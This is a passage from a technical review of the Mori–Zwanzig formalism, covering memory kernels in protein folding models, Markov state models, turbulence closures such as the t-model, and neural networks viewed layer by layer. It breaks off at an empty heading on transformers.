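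This argument is correct and applies to some current work. *DiffGLE* (Jeong and Nadkarni, 2024) adjusts a kernel until the simulated velocity autocorrelation function matches a reference. In one test, on a star-shaped polymer, friction and noise are the only forces. The fit had a root-mean-square error of 0.020, compared with 0.076 for the best memoryless friction. This shows that the fitting method works and that one friction coefficient is not enough, but the fitted equation contains no information about the polymer beyond the function used to train it.

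The argument also applies to a forecast in the review by Dalton and colleagues. They remove the seasonal and other slow changes from Berlin's daily maximum temperatures and predict the rest with a generalised Langevin equation. Its one-day forecasts were more accurate than those of a commercial weather website. But the remaining fluctuations are nearly Gaussian and the force in the equation is linear, so the autocorrelation function would give the same forecasts without the equation.

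The free-energy profile of a folding model has two wells, so the model spends most of its time around two separate values of x. No Gaussian process does this, so the autocorrelation function alone does not determine how the model behaves. The inputs are a histogram of x and a few correlation functions, and they do not include folding times. The predicted folding times could have been wrong, as they were for Trp-cage with a constant kernel.

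A more cautious critic could object that the inputs already contain the folding time. If a protein switches between two states, the slow decay of its autocorrelation function gives the sum of the folding and unfolding rates, and the histogram gives their ratio, which together determine both rates. A kernel extracted from correlations over very long times might therefore already contain these rates.

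But Widder and Schilling's argument does not explain the results of Tepper and colleagues. Their kernels use correlations over at most 40 nanoseconds, while folding takes microseconds. The histogram cannot supply the missing time scale, because shuffling the frames of the simulation would leave it unchanged. The model combines the two to predict a time scale that neither contains. The argument does limit what counts as evidence for these models. For instance, the match in mean squared displacement is weak support, because the second derivative of the mean squared displacement is twice the velocity autocorrelation function, which was used in the fit.

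The predictions are still less impressive than they would be for a new protein. The free-energy profile comes from a simulation in which the protein folds and unfolds many times, so the folding time could have been measured directly from the same simulation. A harder test would be to obtain the profile without waiting for the protein to fold, take the kernel from short simulations, and predict the folding time before measuring it.

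A fitted kernel may also fail under new conditions. Klimek and colleagues cite work in which lowering the pH removed certain bonds between parts of a protein and greatly reduced the slowest friction, so a kernel fitted at one pH would be wrong at the other. Lyu and Lei (2024), in *On the Generalization Ability of Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics Models for Non-Equilibrium Processes*, found a similar problem in a polymer melt. A model that followed only each molecule's centre of mass reproduced the motion near equilibrium but failed when the melt flowed, because flow stretches the molecules and changes the unresolved part.

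### Would a better coordinate remove the memory?

The long memory kernels might also reflect a poor choice of coordinate more than anything about folding. In the two-variable example, x had memory but a suitable combination of x and y had none. Likewise, the right coordinate for a protein might make its folding Markovian.

Dalton and colleagues accept part of this. They conclude that the fraction of native contacts is a poor coordinate when judged by its memory, although earlier work on the same simulations found it the best at identifying the states in which a protein is crossing the barrier. That work used the *transition-path probability*, the chance that a protein with a given x is on its way from one state to the other. But *Non-Markovianity increases transition path probability* (2025) reports that memory raises this probability, so a high value does not guarantee that a coordinate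 has little memory.

Klimek and colleagues tried several other familiar coordinates for λ-repressor. The memory kernels differed, but all decayed similarly slowly. Someone may still find a better coordinate. Well-chosen variables can improve a model. When Lyu and Lei added a few variables per molecule to their model of a polymer melt, chosen because they relax slowly, it correctly predicted the melt's behaviour under flow.

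Experimenters have less freedom to choose the coordinate. They usually measure the distance between two points on the protein, either from energy transfer between two dyes or by pulling on the molecule, and have to accept whatever memory that distance has. Even in a simulation, one coordinate may not be enough. Klimek and colleagues found that the protein's shapes at the top of the barrier vary widely even though they all have the same x. Which of these shapes the protein has depends partly on how it reached the barrier, and a description by x alone can represent that only through memory. Models that sort the shapes into discrete states can instead keep some of this information in the present state.

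## Molecular motion as jumps between a few states

A *Markov state model* describes a molecule's motion as jumps between a finite number of states, each a set of similar shapes. To build one, researchers assign every frame of a simulation to a state and count how often a molecule that starts in one state is in each state after a fixed time, the *lag time*. Dividing these counts by the total for each starting state gives a *transition matrix*, and multiplying the matrix by itself predicts the probabilities at later times. Many short simulations can therefore predict a process that takes much longer than any one of them, provided the jumps have no memory.

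### How merging states creates memory

Take a molecule with three states in a row and these probabilities for each step of time:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| from 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| from 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

These jumps are Markovian, and in the long run the molecule spends a third of its time in each state. If we merge states 1 and 2 into a single state A, the molecule can leave A only from state 2. While in A, it is in state 2 half of the time, so on average it leaves A with probability 0.05 per step. But a molecule that has just arrived from state 3 must be in state 2, so its probability of leaving is 0.1. If it stays, the probability falls to 0.089 at the next step and 0.079 at the one after, and it approaches 0.038 for a molecule that has been in A for a long time. The probability of leaving therefore depends on how long the molecule has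 been in A, not only on its being in A now.

Ignoring this memory makes the model relax too fast. If the populations of A and state 3 start away from their long-run values, a memoryless two-state model multiplies the difference at each step by one minus the sum of the two probabilities of leaving. Here the factor is 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85, giving a relaxation time of −1/ln 0.85 = 6.2 steps. Counting jumps over two steps gives probabilities of 0.09 and 0.18, a factor of 0.73 and a relaxation time of 6.4 steps. The slowest relaxation of the original three states has a factor of 0.9 per step, or a relaxation time of 9.5 steps. Both two-state estimates are too short because a molecule that has just crossed into A often crosses straight back, and the memoryless model treats these quick returns as independent jumps.

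### A longer lag time and its price

The usual remedy is to lengthen the lag time until the molecule's next jump no longer depends on where it entered its current state. Modellers plot the estimated relaxation time against the lag time and look for where the curve levels off. They then apply the *Chapman–Kolmogorov test*, which checks whether the transition matrix counted directly over m lag times agrees with the mth power of the matrix for one lag time, as it should if the jumps have no memory.

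For the merged states, the factor counted over n steps is

0.75 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.7ⁿ

Over two steps this is 0.73, close enough to the predicted 0.85² = 0.7225 that the prediction appears to hold. Over ten steps it is 0.27, while the prediction is 0.20. A test over short times can therefore miss an error that makes the relaxation time a third too short.

The estimated relaxation time improves slowly as the lag time increases. It is 7.6 steps at a lag of 10 steps and 8.4 at a lag of 20, and it comes within 5% of the true value only at a lag of 52. By then the populations have covered 99.7% of the way to equilibrium, so the model has nearly the right relaxation time but cannot show the relaxation happening. Convergence is slow because of the 0.75 in the formula. A quarter of the initial difference disappears quickly, and the estimate spreads this early loss over the whole lag time, so the error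 shrinks only in inverse proportion to the lag.

A long lag time also needs longer simulations. In *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, Weare and Dinner (2026) point out that a long lag time leaves fewer independent segments to count in the same amount of data.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters, and Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026) collected their separate opinions in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*. Gregory Bowman uses the plot of relaxation times mainly to rule out very bad models, and regards comparison with experiment as the real test. Daniel Zuckerman objects to lag times that can reach about 100 nanoseconds, because important events may happen within them. He would instead give up the Markov assumption and use a separate matrix for directional processes such as folding.

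The three-state example shows why that can work. Starting from state 1, the molecule takes 30 steps on average to reach state 3, but the merged model predicts 1/0.05 = 20. If every molecule that reaches state 3 restarts at once in state 1, and only those trajectories are counted, then in the steady state a third of the molecules in A are in state 2. The probability of leaving A is then 1/30 per step, and the predicted time is exactly 30 steps, with a lag time of one. The matrix depends on how the data are spread within each state, and restarting makes that spread the right one for predicting this time. Producing trajectories with that spread, or reweighting existing ones to imitate it, is hard when the transition is rare. The method also gives averages such as this one, not the whole course of the relaxation.

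### When merging creates no memory

Merging creates no memory, whatever the starting distribution, if all the states in a group have the same probability of jumping into each other group. This condition is called *lumpability*. When it holds, knowing the molecule's exact state within its group does not help predict the next group. The past does not help either, because it could help only by revealing that exact state. If the condition fails, the merged states may still be memoryless for special starting distributions, but no single transition matrix is right for every starting distribution.

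The projection P averages a quantity over each group. Lumpability means that if a quantity depends only on the group, its expected next value also depends only on the group. The fluctuating term is then zero from the start, and so is the memory term.

States 1 and 2 fail the condition because state 1 never jumps to state 3, while state 2 does so with probability 0.1. States 1 and 3 satisfy it because each jumps to state 2 with probability 0.1. Merging these two ends of the row gives an exactly Markovian model that passes the Chapman–Kolmogorov test at every lag time. Its only relaxation time is 2.8 steps. It cannot represent the exchange between the two ends, which has a relaxation time of 9.5 steps. Choosing which states to merge only to remove memory can therefore produce a model that misses the process of interest.

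The states of a protein model almost never satisfy lumpability exactly, so modellers rely on time-scale separation between motion within a state and jumps out of it.

### Keeping a short kernel instead

A *generalised master equation* keeps the memory. If T(t) is the transition matrix counted over a time t, the equation is

dT/dt = T′(0) T(t) + ∫ K(s) T(t−s) ds

with s running from 0 to t. The memory kernel K is now a matrix with an entry for each pair of states. Cao, Montoya-Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *On the advantages of exploiting memory in Markov state models*, call a model of this kind a *quasi-Markov state model*. They estimate K from short simulations, set it to zero beyond a cut-off, and use the equation to predict all later times.

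The equation has no fluctuating term because it describes averages over an equilibrium ensemble, as Dominic, Sayer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building insightful, memory-enriched models to capture long-time biochemical processes from short-time simulations*. The molecules within each starting state have their equilibrium spread, and the fluctuating term averages to zero over that spread. If the molecules all started in state 2 instead of being spread evenly over A, the term would return.

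Finding the kernel takes no more than matrix multiplication. In whole steps of time, one can write the equation as

T(n) = K(1)T(n−1) + K(2)T(n−2) + ... + K(n)

where T(0) is the identity matrix. Setting n = 1 gives K(1) = T(1), the ordinary Markov state model. Setting n = 2 gives K(2) = T(2) − T(1)², which is exactly the amount by which the model fails the Chapman–Kolmogorov test over two steps. In general,

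K(n) = T(n) − [K(1)T(n−1) + ... + K(n−1)T(1)]

so each new value of the kernel needs only the counted matrices and the earlier values. It is a discrete relative of the Volterra equation for Mori's kernel. Quasi-Markov state models usually work with time derivatives of T, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

For the merged states, the factors 0.85, 0.73 and 0.6325 for one, two and three steps can replace the matrices. Then K(2) is 0.0075, and K(3) is 0.6325 − 0.85 × 0.73 − 0.0075 × 0.85 = 0.0056. Each later value is three quarters of the one before. The values are small, but leaving them out shortens the relaxation time from 9.5 steps to 6.2. A model that keeps the first 13 values gives a relaxation time within 5% of the true value, so it needs transition counts over at most 13 steps instead of 52. It also gives the populations at every step.

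### What the kernel saves in practice

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simple kinetic model, the WW domain, and alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used as a test case. With only a handful of states, the method needed simulations 5 to 10 times shorter than a Markov state model did. For a four-state model of the WW domain, Xuhui Huang's *Non-Markovian Dynamic Models of Protein Conformational Changes* gives a kernel cut-off of 15 nanoseconds, compared with a lag time of 200 nanoseconds. For alanine dipeptide, Dominic and colleagues found a cut-off of 1.5 picoseconds, compared with a lag time of 10 picoseconds.

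How much less data is needed depends on what one wants to predict. Dominic and colleagues also developed a variant in which the rates change with time and then settle to constants, so it needs no integral over the past. For the state probabilities of the WW domain, this variant needed 25 nanoseconds of data instead of 200. To predict the folding time within 5% of the reference in a three-state model, it needed 168 nanoseconds instead of 452, which is a reduction of less than a factor of three.

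Noise is the main practical difficulty, because the kernel depends on differences between matrices that already contain counting errors. Dominic and colleagues met this problem with argonaute, a protein that uses a short piece of RNA to recognise messenger RNA. With a cut-off of 35 nanoseconds, a quasi-Markov model agreed with the simulations to within their error bars. A cut-off of 45 nanoseconds should have improved the model, but its predictions no longer settled to an equilibrium. Averaging the late, noisy part of the time-dependent variant removed the instability, and about 50 nanoseconds of data were then enough. By extrapolating from this model well beyond their 150 nanoseconds of transition data, they estimate that a memoryless model with the same four states would need a lag time of about 60 microseconds.

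Sartore, Teichmann and Stock (2024) point out in *Markov-type state models to describe non-Markovian dynamics* that the kernel is computed from the counted matrices, so it cannot improve on them within the time they cover. It is useful for predicting what happens afterwards. They tested such predictions on a 300-microsecond simulation of villin with about 30 folding events, cut into 10,000 pieces of 30 nanoseconds each. Models built from the pieces looked much like those built from the whole, although folding takes about 2 microseconds. The pieces had an advantage over real short simulations, because their starting points came from a trajectory in which the protein had already folded and unfolded many times. The ordinary Markov state model also did well for most of the 12 states, and the kernel helped mainly with badly defined ones.

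Their tests on four states in a row, merged into two pairs, show how misleading a kernel's duration can be. When jumps within a pair were as likely as jumps between pairs, the kernel faded over 2.8 steps. When jumps between pairs were five times as likely, it faded over only 0.8 steps, but it was about twenty times larger. In this second case, the relaxation time calculated without memory was 87% too short. Including the kernel reduced the error to 27%, and some error remained at least partly because they discarded the kernel once it had fallen to a tenth of its first value.

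### One term beyond the Markov approximation

Some applications need only one term beyond the Markov approximation, K(2) in the notation above. Weare and Dinner describe one such study of insulin, which forms pairs that have to separate before the hormone can bind to its receptor. The simulations were each only 5 nanoseconds long and totalled about 94 microseconds, while the estimated time for a pair to separate was about 100 milliseconds.

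The effect of adding one memory term depends on the lag time. For the merged states, adding K(2) to a model with a lag time of one step raises the estimated relaxation time only from 6.2 to 6.6. With a lag time of ten steps, it raises the estimate from 7.6 to 9.0, because most of the remaining memory falls within the second interval. The estimate of 9.0 uses counts over 20 steps, and a Markov state model over the same 20 steps gives 8.4.

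For insulin, nobody can run an atomic simulation long enough to check the answer. In *Accurate estimates of dynamical statistics using memory*, Lorpaiboon, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of correction on two systems for which they had reference values, a particle moving among three wells and a peptide of nine amino acids that switches between a left-handed and a right-handed helix. With a few memory terms, they needed trajectories only about a tenth as long. The truncated sum still neglects what the unresolved part contributes after the last term, but they argue that this is less than an ordinary Markov state model neglects, because each added term removes more of the slow motion that the chosen functions can represent.

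### Why good states have a shorter memory than one coordinate

When α3D is described by its fraction of native contacts, the memory lasts about 10 microseconds, while the kernel of the four-state model of the WW domain lasts about 15 nanoseconds. These are different proteins and different kinds of kernel, so the ratio means little. But Weare and Dinner give a reason to expect a shorter memory in the four-state model, which is that a kernel lasts as long as the slowest motion that the resolved variables don't represent. In the three-state example, that motion is the exchange between states 1 and 2, so the kernel shrinks by only a quarter per step. Keeping the two states separate would remove the memory.

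If protein shapes with the same value of a folding coordinate take microseconds to change into one another, the coordinate's memory also lasts for microseconds. States defined by many distances within the protein can separate these shapes, so that the memory kernel includes only the fast motion within each state. Having many states is not enough by itself, because dividing the folding coordinate into a thousand intervals would still put different shapes with the same value in the same interval.

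Finding good states is difficult. In the collection by Zuckerman and colleagues, Vincent Voelz warns about methods that automatically look for the slowest motions. If one simulation unfolds among many that start from a folded protein, that unfolding can look like the most important motion in the data. Using more states also requires more data, because each state must have enough jumps to count. Bowman notes that a model with 50,000 states is hard to interpret or even to draw. Merging them into a few makes the model readable but usually brings back some memory.

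Even with few states, a master equation has an advantage when friction varies along a coordinate, because each pair of states has its own kernel entry, which accounts for the variation. When the friction is the same everywhere, a generalised Langevin equation needs less data, because every part of the trajectory helps to estimate one kernel, whether or not the molecule visits all its states. *Data-driven, non-Markovian modelling of weather in the presence of non-stationary, non-Gaussian* (2026) compares the two descriptions.

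## Fluid equations cut off at a finite resolution

Sorting a protein's shapes into states works best when the protein moves much faster within a state than between states. A turbulent fluid has no such separation of timescales, because its eddies come in every size from the width of the flow down to the scale at which viscosity damps them out. A simulation that keeps only the large eddies therefore leaves out some that are only slightly smaller and faster than the ones it keeps.

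The simplest equation with this problem is the Burgers equation, for a velocity u along a line:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here ν is the viscosity. The term u ∂u/∂x describes the fluid carrying its own velocity along. Fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it, so a smooth wave steepens into a *shock*, a large change in velocity over a very short distance. The shock removes energy at a rate that hardly depends on ν when ν is small.

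### Energy with nowhere to go

One can write u as a sum of waves, or *modes*: u = a₁ sin x + a₂ sin 2x + a₃ sin 3x + ... A simulation of limited resolution keeps the first few amplitudes as its resolved variables and drops the rest. With negligible viscosity, the first two amplitudes obey

da₁/dt = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + ...)/2

da₂/dt = −a₁²/2 + a₁a₃ + a₂a₄ + ...

The products come from the term u ∂u/∂x and couple every kept mode to dropped ones. Mode 1 drives mode 2 through the term −a₁²/2, and mode 2 acts back on mode 1 through a₁a₂/2.

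The crudest reduced model sets all the dropped amplitudes to zero. If it keeps modes 1 and 2, the equations become da₁/dt = a₁a₂/2 and da₂/dt = −a₁²/2. These equations conserve the energy, which is proportional to a₁² + a₂². If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0 at time 0, the solution is a₁ = 1/cosh(t/2) and a₂ = −tanh(t/2). By time 10, mode 2 holds 99.98% of the original energy. In the true solution, a shock forms at time 1, and the wave has lost about 95% of its energy by time 10.

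Mode 2 collects the energy because it is the last mode in the model. In the full equation, it would pass energy to modes 3 and 4, and so on down to scales where viscosity removes it. If the model keeps more modes, the energy spreads over all of them and the simulated velocity fills with fine ripples. The Navier–Stokes equation has the same kind of product term, so a simulation too coarse for viscosity to act has the same problem. Fluid engineers call a term that makes up for the dropped modes a *closure*.

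### Optimal prediction

In papers from 2000 and 2002, Alexandre Chorin, Ole Hald and Raz Kupferman treated this as a problem of prediction from partial data, where the initial values of the resolved variables are known but the rest have only a probability distribution. *Optimal prediction* seeks the future values of the resolved variables, averaged over the unknown initial values. It applies Zwanzig's projection, the conditional expectation, to the whole generalised Langevin equation. The fluctuating term drops out because its projection is zero.

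Averaging removes the noise, but the remaining equation contains the average of a nonlinear drift, which is not the same as the drift at the average values. Chorin and Stinis describe the usual workaround, which is to treat the two as equal. The solution is also only a mean, and an average over many turbulent flows is smoother than any one of them.

The fluctuating term F can also vanish without averaging. *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems*, by Gouasmi, Parish and Duraisamy, uses a projection that sets the dropped modes to zero. This is Zwanzig's projection for an ensemble in which every dropped mode starts at zero. Since PF = 0, F is zero for every member of that ensemble, and the closure contains only memory. The same happens in the spring model when the bath starts at rest with unstretched springs. This simplification holds only for a flow that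 starts smooth, because in a simulation that starts from developed turbulence, the dropped modes contain energy and the fluctuating term returns.

### The t-model

The memory term is still an integral over the orthogonal dynamics, which nobody can compute for a realistic flow. The *t-model* replaces the integral with its present integrand multiplied by the time since the start:

dx/dt = exp(tL) PLx + t exp(tL) PLQLx

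Chorin and Stinis derive this approximation to the memory term by assuming that the orthogonal dynamics hardly differs from the true dynamics, so that exp(tQL) is close to exp(tL). With PL written as L − QL, the integrand of the memory term is exp(sL)(L − QL) exp((t−s)QL) QLx. Replacing exp((t−s)QL) with exp((t−s)L) lets the two exponentials combine into exp(tL). The integrand then no longer depends on s, so integrating from 0 to t multiplies it by t. For small t, the error is of order t².

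Take the Burgers equation with only mode 1 resolved. Simple truncation gives da₁/dt = 0, so a₁ stays at 1 forever. For the t-model, the unresolved part of da₁/dt is (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + ...)/2. When the dropped modes are zero, a₂ changes at the rate −a₁²/2, so this unresolved part changes at the rate −a₁³/4. The model is therefore

da₁/dt = −t a₁³/4

In effect, it assumes that mode 1 has driven mode 2 at its present strength ever since the start. Its solution from a₁ = 1 is a₁ = 1/√(1 + t²/4), which one can compare with the exact solution for vanishing viscosity:

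| Time | True a₁ | t-model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.894 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |

A single equation with no adjustable constant stays within about 12% throughout, and both amplitudes approach 2/t. Hald and Stinis, in *Application of the t-model of optimal prediction*, likewise report that the model captures the decay rate of Burgers solutions exactly. They also applied it to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and in two dimensions it preserves energy, as it should.

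They note that the model is guaranteed to remain stable. This is because the closure can only remove energy. In the one-mode case, the energy a₁²/2 falls at the rate t(a₁²/2)², which is t times the square of the rate at which mode 1 drives mode 2. With more modes, the rate of energy loss is t times the sum of such squares over all dropped modes, so it is never negative.

The exact decay rate is only a modest success, because a scaling argument largely explains it. Without viscosity, doubling the velocity everywhere makes everything happen twice as fast. In any model with this property, a₁ must fall as 1/t if the solution eventually stops depending on its initial amplitude. The t-model has the property because it contains no time constant of its own. The model's correct factor of 2 in front of 1/t is more surprising, because this argument doesn't determine it.

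Outside such cases the t-model can fail badly. For the two-variable example, dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x − γy, it gives dx/dt = −tx, whatever the value of γ. With γ = 10 the true memory is short, and at time 3 the true x is 0.75, but the t-model gives 0.01. With γ = 0 the kernel never fades and the true x is cos t, but the t-model's solution never oscillates. The t-model needs x(s) to change slowly as well as the kernel, because the integrand contains both.

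Chorin and Stinis also discuss the pair of coupled oscillators whose averaged equations oscillate forever. The t-model adds a damping term whose coefficient grows with time, and they call the numerical results gratifying. They wrote in 2005 that nobody knew an effective method for memory of intermediate length, which is too long for short-memory approximations and too short for the t-model.

### How long the memory lasts

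In the two-mode Burgers system, one can expand the exact kernel for a₁ in powers of the elapsed time s:

−(a₁³/4)(1 − a₁²s²/4 + ...)

The memory starts to fade after about 2/a₁, and a₁ itself changes over about the same time. Chorin and Stinis consider this the general case, in which there is no separation of scales and memory decays at roughly the same rate as the solution.

A natural closure for such a kernel multiplies the present integrand by a memory length τ instead of by t. But a constant τ introduces a time scale that the flow does not have. In the one-mode model it gives a₁ = 1/√(1 + τt/2), so for τ = 1 the amplitude at time 100 is 0.14, seven times too large. If τ is instead 2/a₁, the memory lengthens as the flow slows down, and a₁ = 1/(1 + t/2). The amplitude at time 100 is then 0.0196, very close to the true value. Early on, this closure is less accurate than the t-model, giving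 0.67 at time 1.

Eric Parish and Karthik Duraisamy developed finite-memory closures for *large-eddy simulation*, the standard method of computing only the larger eddies of a turbulent flow. According to Wang and colleagues, these closures improved predictions of how much energy passes between kept and dropped scales. A later version adjusts the memory length during the simulation, which the one-mode example suggests is worth doing.

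Gouasmi and colleagues estimated the kernel to find out whether assuming a finite memory is reasonable, but did not build a closure. Their method replaces the equation for the orthogonal dynamics with an ordinary simulation. At each moment they subtract the rate of change that the kept modes would produce on their own. They then add a small disturbance in the direction the flow is moving and record its effect on the kept modes.

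Because the disturbance is tiny, the kept modes hardly move in this artificial simulation. The method therefore measures how the dropped modes would respond if the kept ones stood still, much as constrained dynamics does for a protein. The method is exact for linear systems. For nonlinear ones it is an approximation, most doubtful when the kept and dropped modes change equally fast. In the two-mode system, it gives a kernel of −a₁³/4 at every elapsed time, so it misses the fading.

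The method did better with more dropped modes. Gouasmi and colleagues simulated the Burgers equation with 1,048 modes and a viscosity of 0.001, treated the first 64 as resolved, and compared the integrated kernel with the true contribution of the dropped modes. The two agreed well for kept modes near the cutoff, but the method underestimated the contribution to the largest scales. The estimated kernels had a finite length, which shrank roughly as a power law as more modes were kept. This shortening does not by itself create a gap between fast and slow modes, because the added modes are also faster than the ones already in the model.

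Gouasmi and colleagues found a much shorter memory for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of chaotic motion. In this equation, mode k grows at the rate k² − νk⁴ when its amplitude is small. At the viscosity used in the Burgers test, modes up to number 31 grow and all higher ones decay. They kept 32 modes, so every dropped mode was damped, most of them strongly. Chorin and Stinis cite evidence that the length of memory in this equation depends heavily on whether the model resolves all the growing modes. A cutoff above the growing modes can therefore restore a separation of time scales, but no cutoff does this for inviscid Burgers flow.

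### Learning the memory by regression

If the equations give no usable kernel, one can try to fit it to data, as researchers do for proteins. Yen Ting Lin and co-workers proposed a general way to do this in 2021 and extended it to nonlinear fits in 2023. The steps are:

1. Fit the next value of the resolved variables as a function of their present value. This is the memoryless part.
2. Fit what is left over as a function of the value one step earlier, without changing the first fit.
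3. Fit what is still left over as a function of the value two steps earlier, and so on.

What remains at the end is the discrete fluctuating term.

The regression takes the place of the projection P. A linear fit gives Mori's projection, and a fit flexible enough to find the average outcome at every value of the resolved variables gives Zwanzig's. A neural network falls between the two, depending on which functions it can represent and how well the training works. The choice of regression therefore changes the memory kernel as well as the quality of the fit.

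Fitting one delay at a time matters too. For the merged molecular states of the previous section, let x record whether the molecule is in group A, with its mean subtracted. The correlation of x with itself is 0.85 after one step and 0.73 after two. Fitting the delays in turn gives coefficients of 0.85 and 0.0075, the same values as in the generalised master equation. An ordinary regression on both delays together gives 0.827 and 0.027. This joint fit has smaller one-step errors because it minimises them over both coefficients, but its second coefficient is not the Mori–Zwanzig kernel.

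The joint fit also leaves an error uncorrelated with both past values, whereas the step-by-step fit guarantees this only for the older value. Mori's fluctuating term is likewise guaranteed to be uncorrelated only with the initial value.

### Particles in a turbulent flow

In *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks* (June 2026), Freitas, de Wit and colleagues applied this approach to small particles drifting in turbulence. The resolved variables are the positions and velocities of 8,000 particles. The unresolved variables are nearly everything about the flow, which they simulated in full on a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 points.

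The model predicts each particle's acceleration with *graph neural networks*, which pass information between nearby particles. One network receives the present configuration, and up to five more each receive an earlier one. The *Kolmogorov time* is roughly how long the smallest eddies take to turn over. The configurations are 0.05 Kolmogorov times apart, so the memory covers at most a quarter of a Kolmogorov time.

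Particles in turbulence undergo extreme accelerations far more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts. The memoryless network strongly underestimated how often this happens. Adding three memory terms improved the distribution, and with five it agreed closely with the full simulation over several orders of magnitude in probability. Memory also improved the statistics of how pairs of particles separate, although the full model slightly overestimated the number of pairs that separate very quickly.

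The statistics are real predictions, because Freitas and colleagues trained the networks on errors in acceleration over five time steps, a twentieth of a Kolmogorov time, and tested the statistics in simulations 2,000 times longer. The comparison does not establish why memory helped, because the model with five memory terms has six networks instead of one, and the team did not test a memoryless model of the same total size.

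The earlier configurations may also help by supplying a particle's recent acceleration. Velocities at two nearby times give this acceleration, which the present positions and velocities do not include. Knowing it may make most of the earlier velocities unnecessary, as in the spring model with an exponential kernel. Giving the present-time network the latest acceleration as an extra input would test this.

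### Kernel or flexible predictor?

Freitas and colleagues follow the Mori–Zwanzig procedure closely when they fit the terms, training each network on the residual left by the earlier ones and then freezing it. They depart from the procedure by using only every fifth time step for the memory and by training on short simulated trajectories instead of single steps. They also omit the fluctuating term when they run the model. They argue that the memory networks represent the systematic influence of the unresolved flow, which is consistent with omitting a term that is not systematic.

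A good fit does not show that the result is the memory kernel, because the step-by-step procedure produces an equation that holds for its training data with any regression. The last term is defined as whatever remains. The same is true of Mori's equation in Widder and Schilling's derivation. Better evidence would come from checking that the remainder is uncorrelated with every function of the oldest configuration that the network can represent and that, in a stationary flow, its correlations match the fitted memory as the fluctuation–dissipation relation requires. Freitas and colleagues mention this relation but do not report testing it.

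For linear systems, *Inverse problems for history-enriched linear model reduction* (Vijaywargiya and Biros, 2026) shows when data determine the memory kernel uniquely. Observing the complete state along many trajectories is enough under mild conditions. Observing only the resolved variables and the initial values of the unresolved ones is enough if the system's equations stay the same over time, but not if they change. Several kernels then fit the data equally well, and Vijaywargiya and Biros choose among them by requiring the fitted operators to vary smoothly in time. Their proofs assume noiseless data and do not cover nonlinear equations such as Navier–Stokes.

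Other networks use the past without trying to recover a kernel. *Merging Memory and Space* (Koren and Lanthaler, 2025) adds a trainable memory layer to a network that predicts fluid flow. It follows earlier work motivated by Mori–Zwanzig, and notes that past states help most when the data are coarse or noisy. *HS-FNO* (Shikhman, 2026) treats a stretch of history as the state, for equations that contain explicit delays or memory. Its error over repeated predictions was 0.094, compared with 0.241 for a network that received only the present state.

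Shikhman also gives a reason why any such method can help. Suppose two equally likely histories end in the same present but lead to futures that differ by d. A predictor that uses only the present then has a mean squared error of at least d²/4. Reducing the error below this bound requires information from the past, but not necessarily a Mori–Zwanzig kernel.

The turbulence model is therefore best regarded as a flexible predictor arranged like a Mori–Zwanzig equation, which may be enough for forecasting. Freitas and colleagues set its memory length, a quarter of a Kolmogorov time, when they chose the number and spacing of the memory terms, so it does not measure the flow's own memory time.

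## A neural network followed layer by layer

The turbulence model uses neural networks to supply the memory term for a fluid. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism also applies to a neural network itself, with the layer number in place of time.

### The equation in discrete steps

Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, derived the exact equation for such a system. They follow functions of the activations, much as one follows observables in the continuous derivation. Let q(0) be the function that gives the network's output from the activations of its last layer, and let q(n) give the output from the activations entering the last n layers. Adding one more layer in front turns q(n) into q(n+1). This step is linear in q(n) even if the layer is nonlinear, so q(n+1) = Gq(n), where G is a linear operator. Since n counts layers back from the output, "time" runs from the output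 towards the input.

The projection P and its complement Q split the right-hand side into two parts:

q(n+1) = GP q(n) + GQ q(n)

Applying Q to both sides gives a rule for the unresolved part:

Q q(n+1) = QGP q(n) + QGQ q(n)

One can solve this rule by repeated substitution, as with y in the two-variable example, and put the result into the first equation:

q(n+1) = GP q(n) + G Σ Φ(n,m) P q(m) + G Φ(n,0) Q q(0)

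The sum runs over earlier steps m from 0 to n−1, and Φ(n,m) is a product of n−m factors QG. Venturi and Li call the three terms streaming, memory and noise. They correspond to the drift, memory and fluctuating terms, except that the streaming term gives a new value rather than a rate of change. Each layer has its own G, so the equation also holds when the layers differ. Earlier discrete versions assumed the same rule at every step.

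The memory fades if QG shrinks the unresolved part at every layer, multiplying the size of every function by at most some fixed constant below 1. The product Φ(n,m) then shrinks exponentially with the number of layers between m and n, and so does the noise term.

### A small network with almost no memory

Venturi and Li illustrate this with a two-layer network, with 20 neurons per layer, trained to reproduce a wavy curve. Each neuron applies the function tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Their P maps a function to its best fit by a constant plus a linear function. The final output is a linear function of the last activations, so Q q(0) is zero and the noise term vanishes. The memory term is the part of the second layer's effect that a linear function can't reproduce.

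Capping the weights into the second layer at 0.1 during training keeps that layer's neurons on the nearly linear part of tanh. With this cap, the unresolved part of q(1) was only 0.00075 times the size of q(0).

The cap explains most of this result. For a network with one neuron per layer and no constant terms, the same ratio is 0.00009 if the weight is 0.1, but 0.37 if the weight is 3. Venturi and Li say that unconstrained training doesn't guarantee a small memory term. In a network with almost no memory, the second layer also adds little. In the example, a single layer with 61 parameters can do nearly the same as the original network with 480.

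A more general theorem covers deeper networks with any weights. It requires adding random noise to the activations at every layer, which is separate from the noise term in the equation. Averaging over this injected noise blurs every function of the activations, which makes QG shrink them. But in very wide networks the noise has to range over ±0.5 after the first layer, ±1.5 after the second, and so on, while the neurons' outputs stay between −1 and 1. Under a closely related condition, the output weights must grow exponentially with depth to keep the output from shrinking toward zero. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the networks people use in practice.

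### What changes in a transformer

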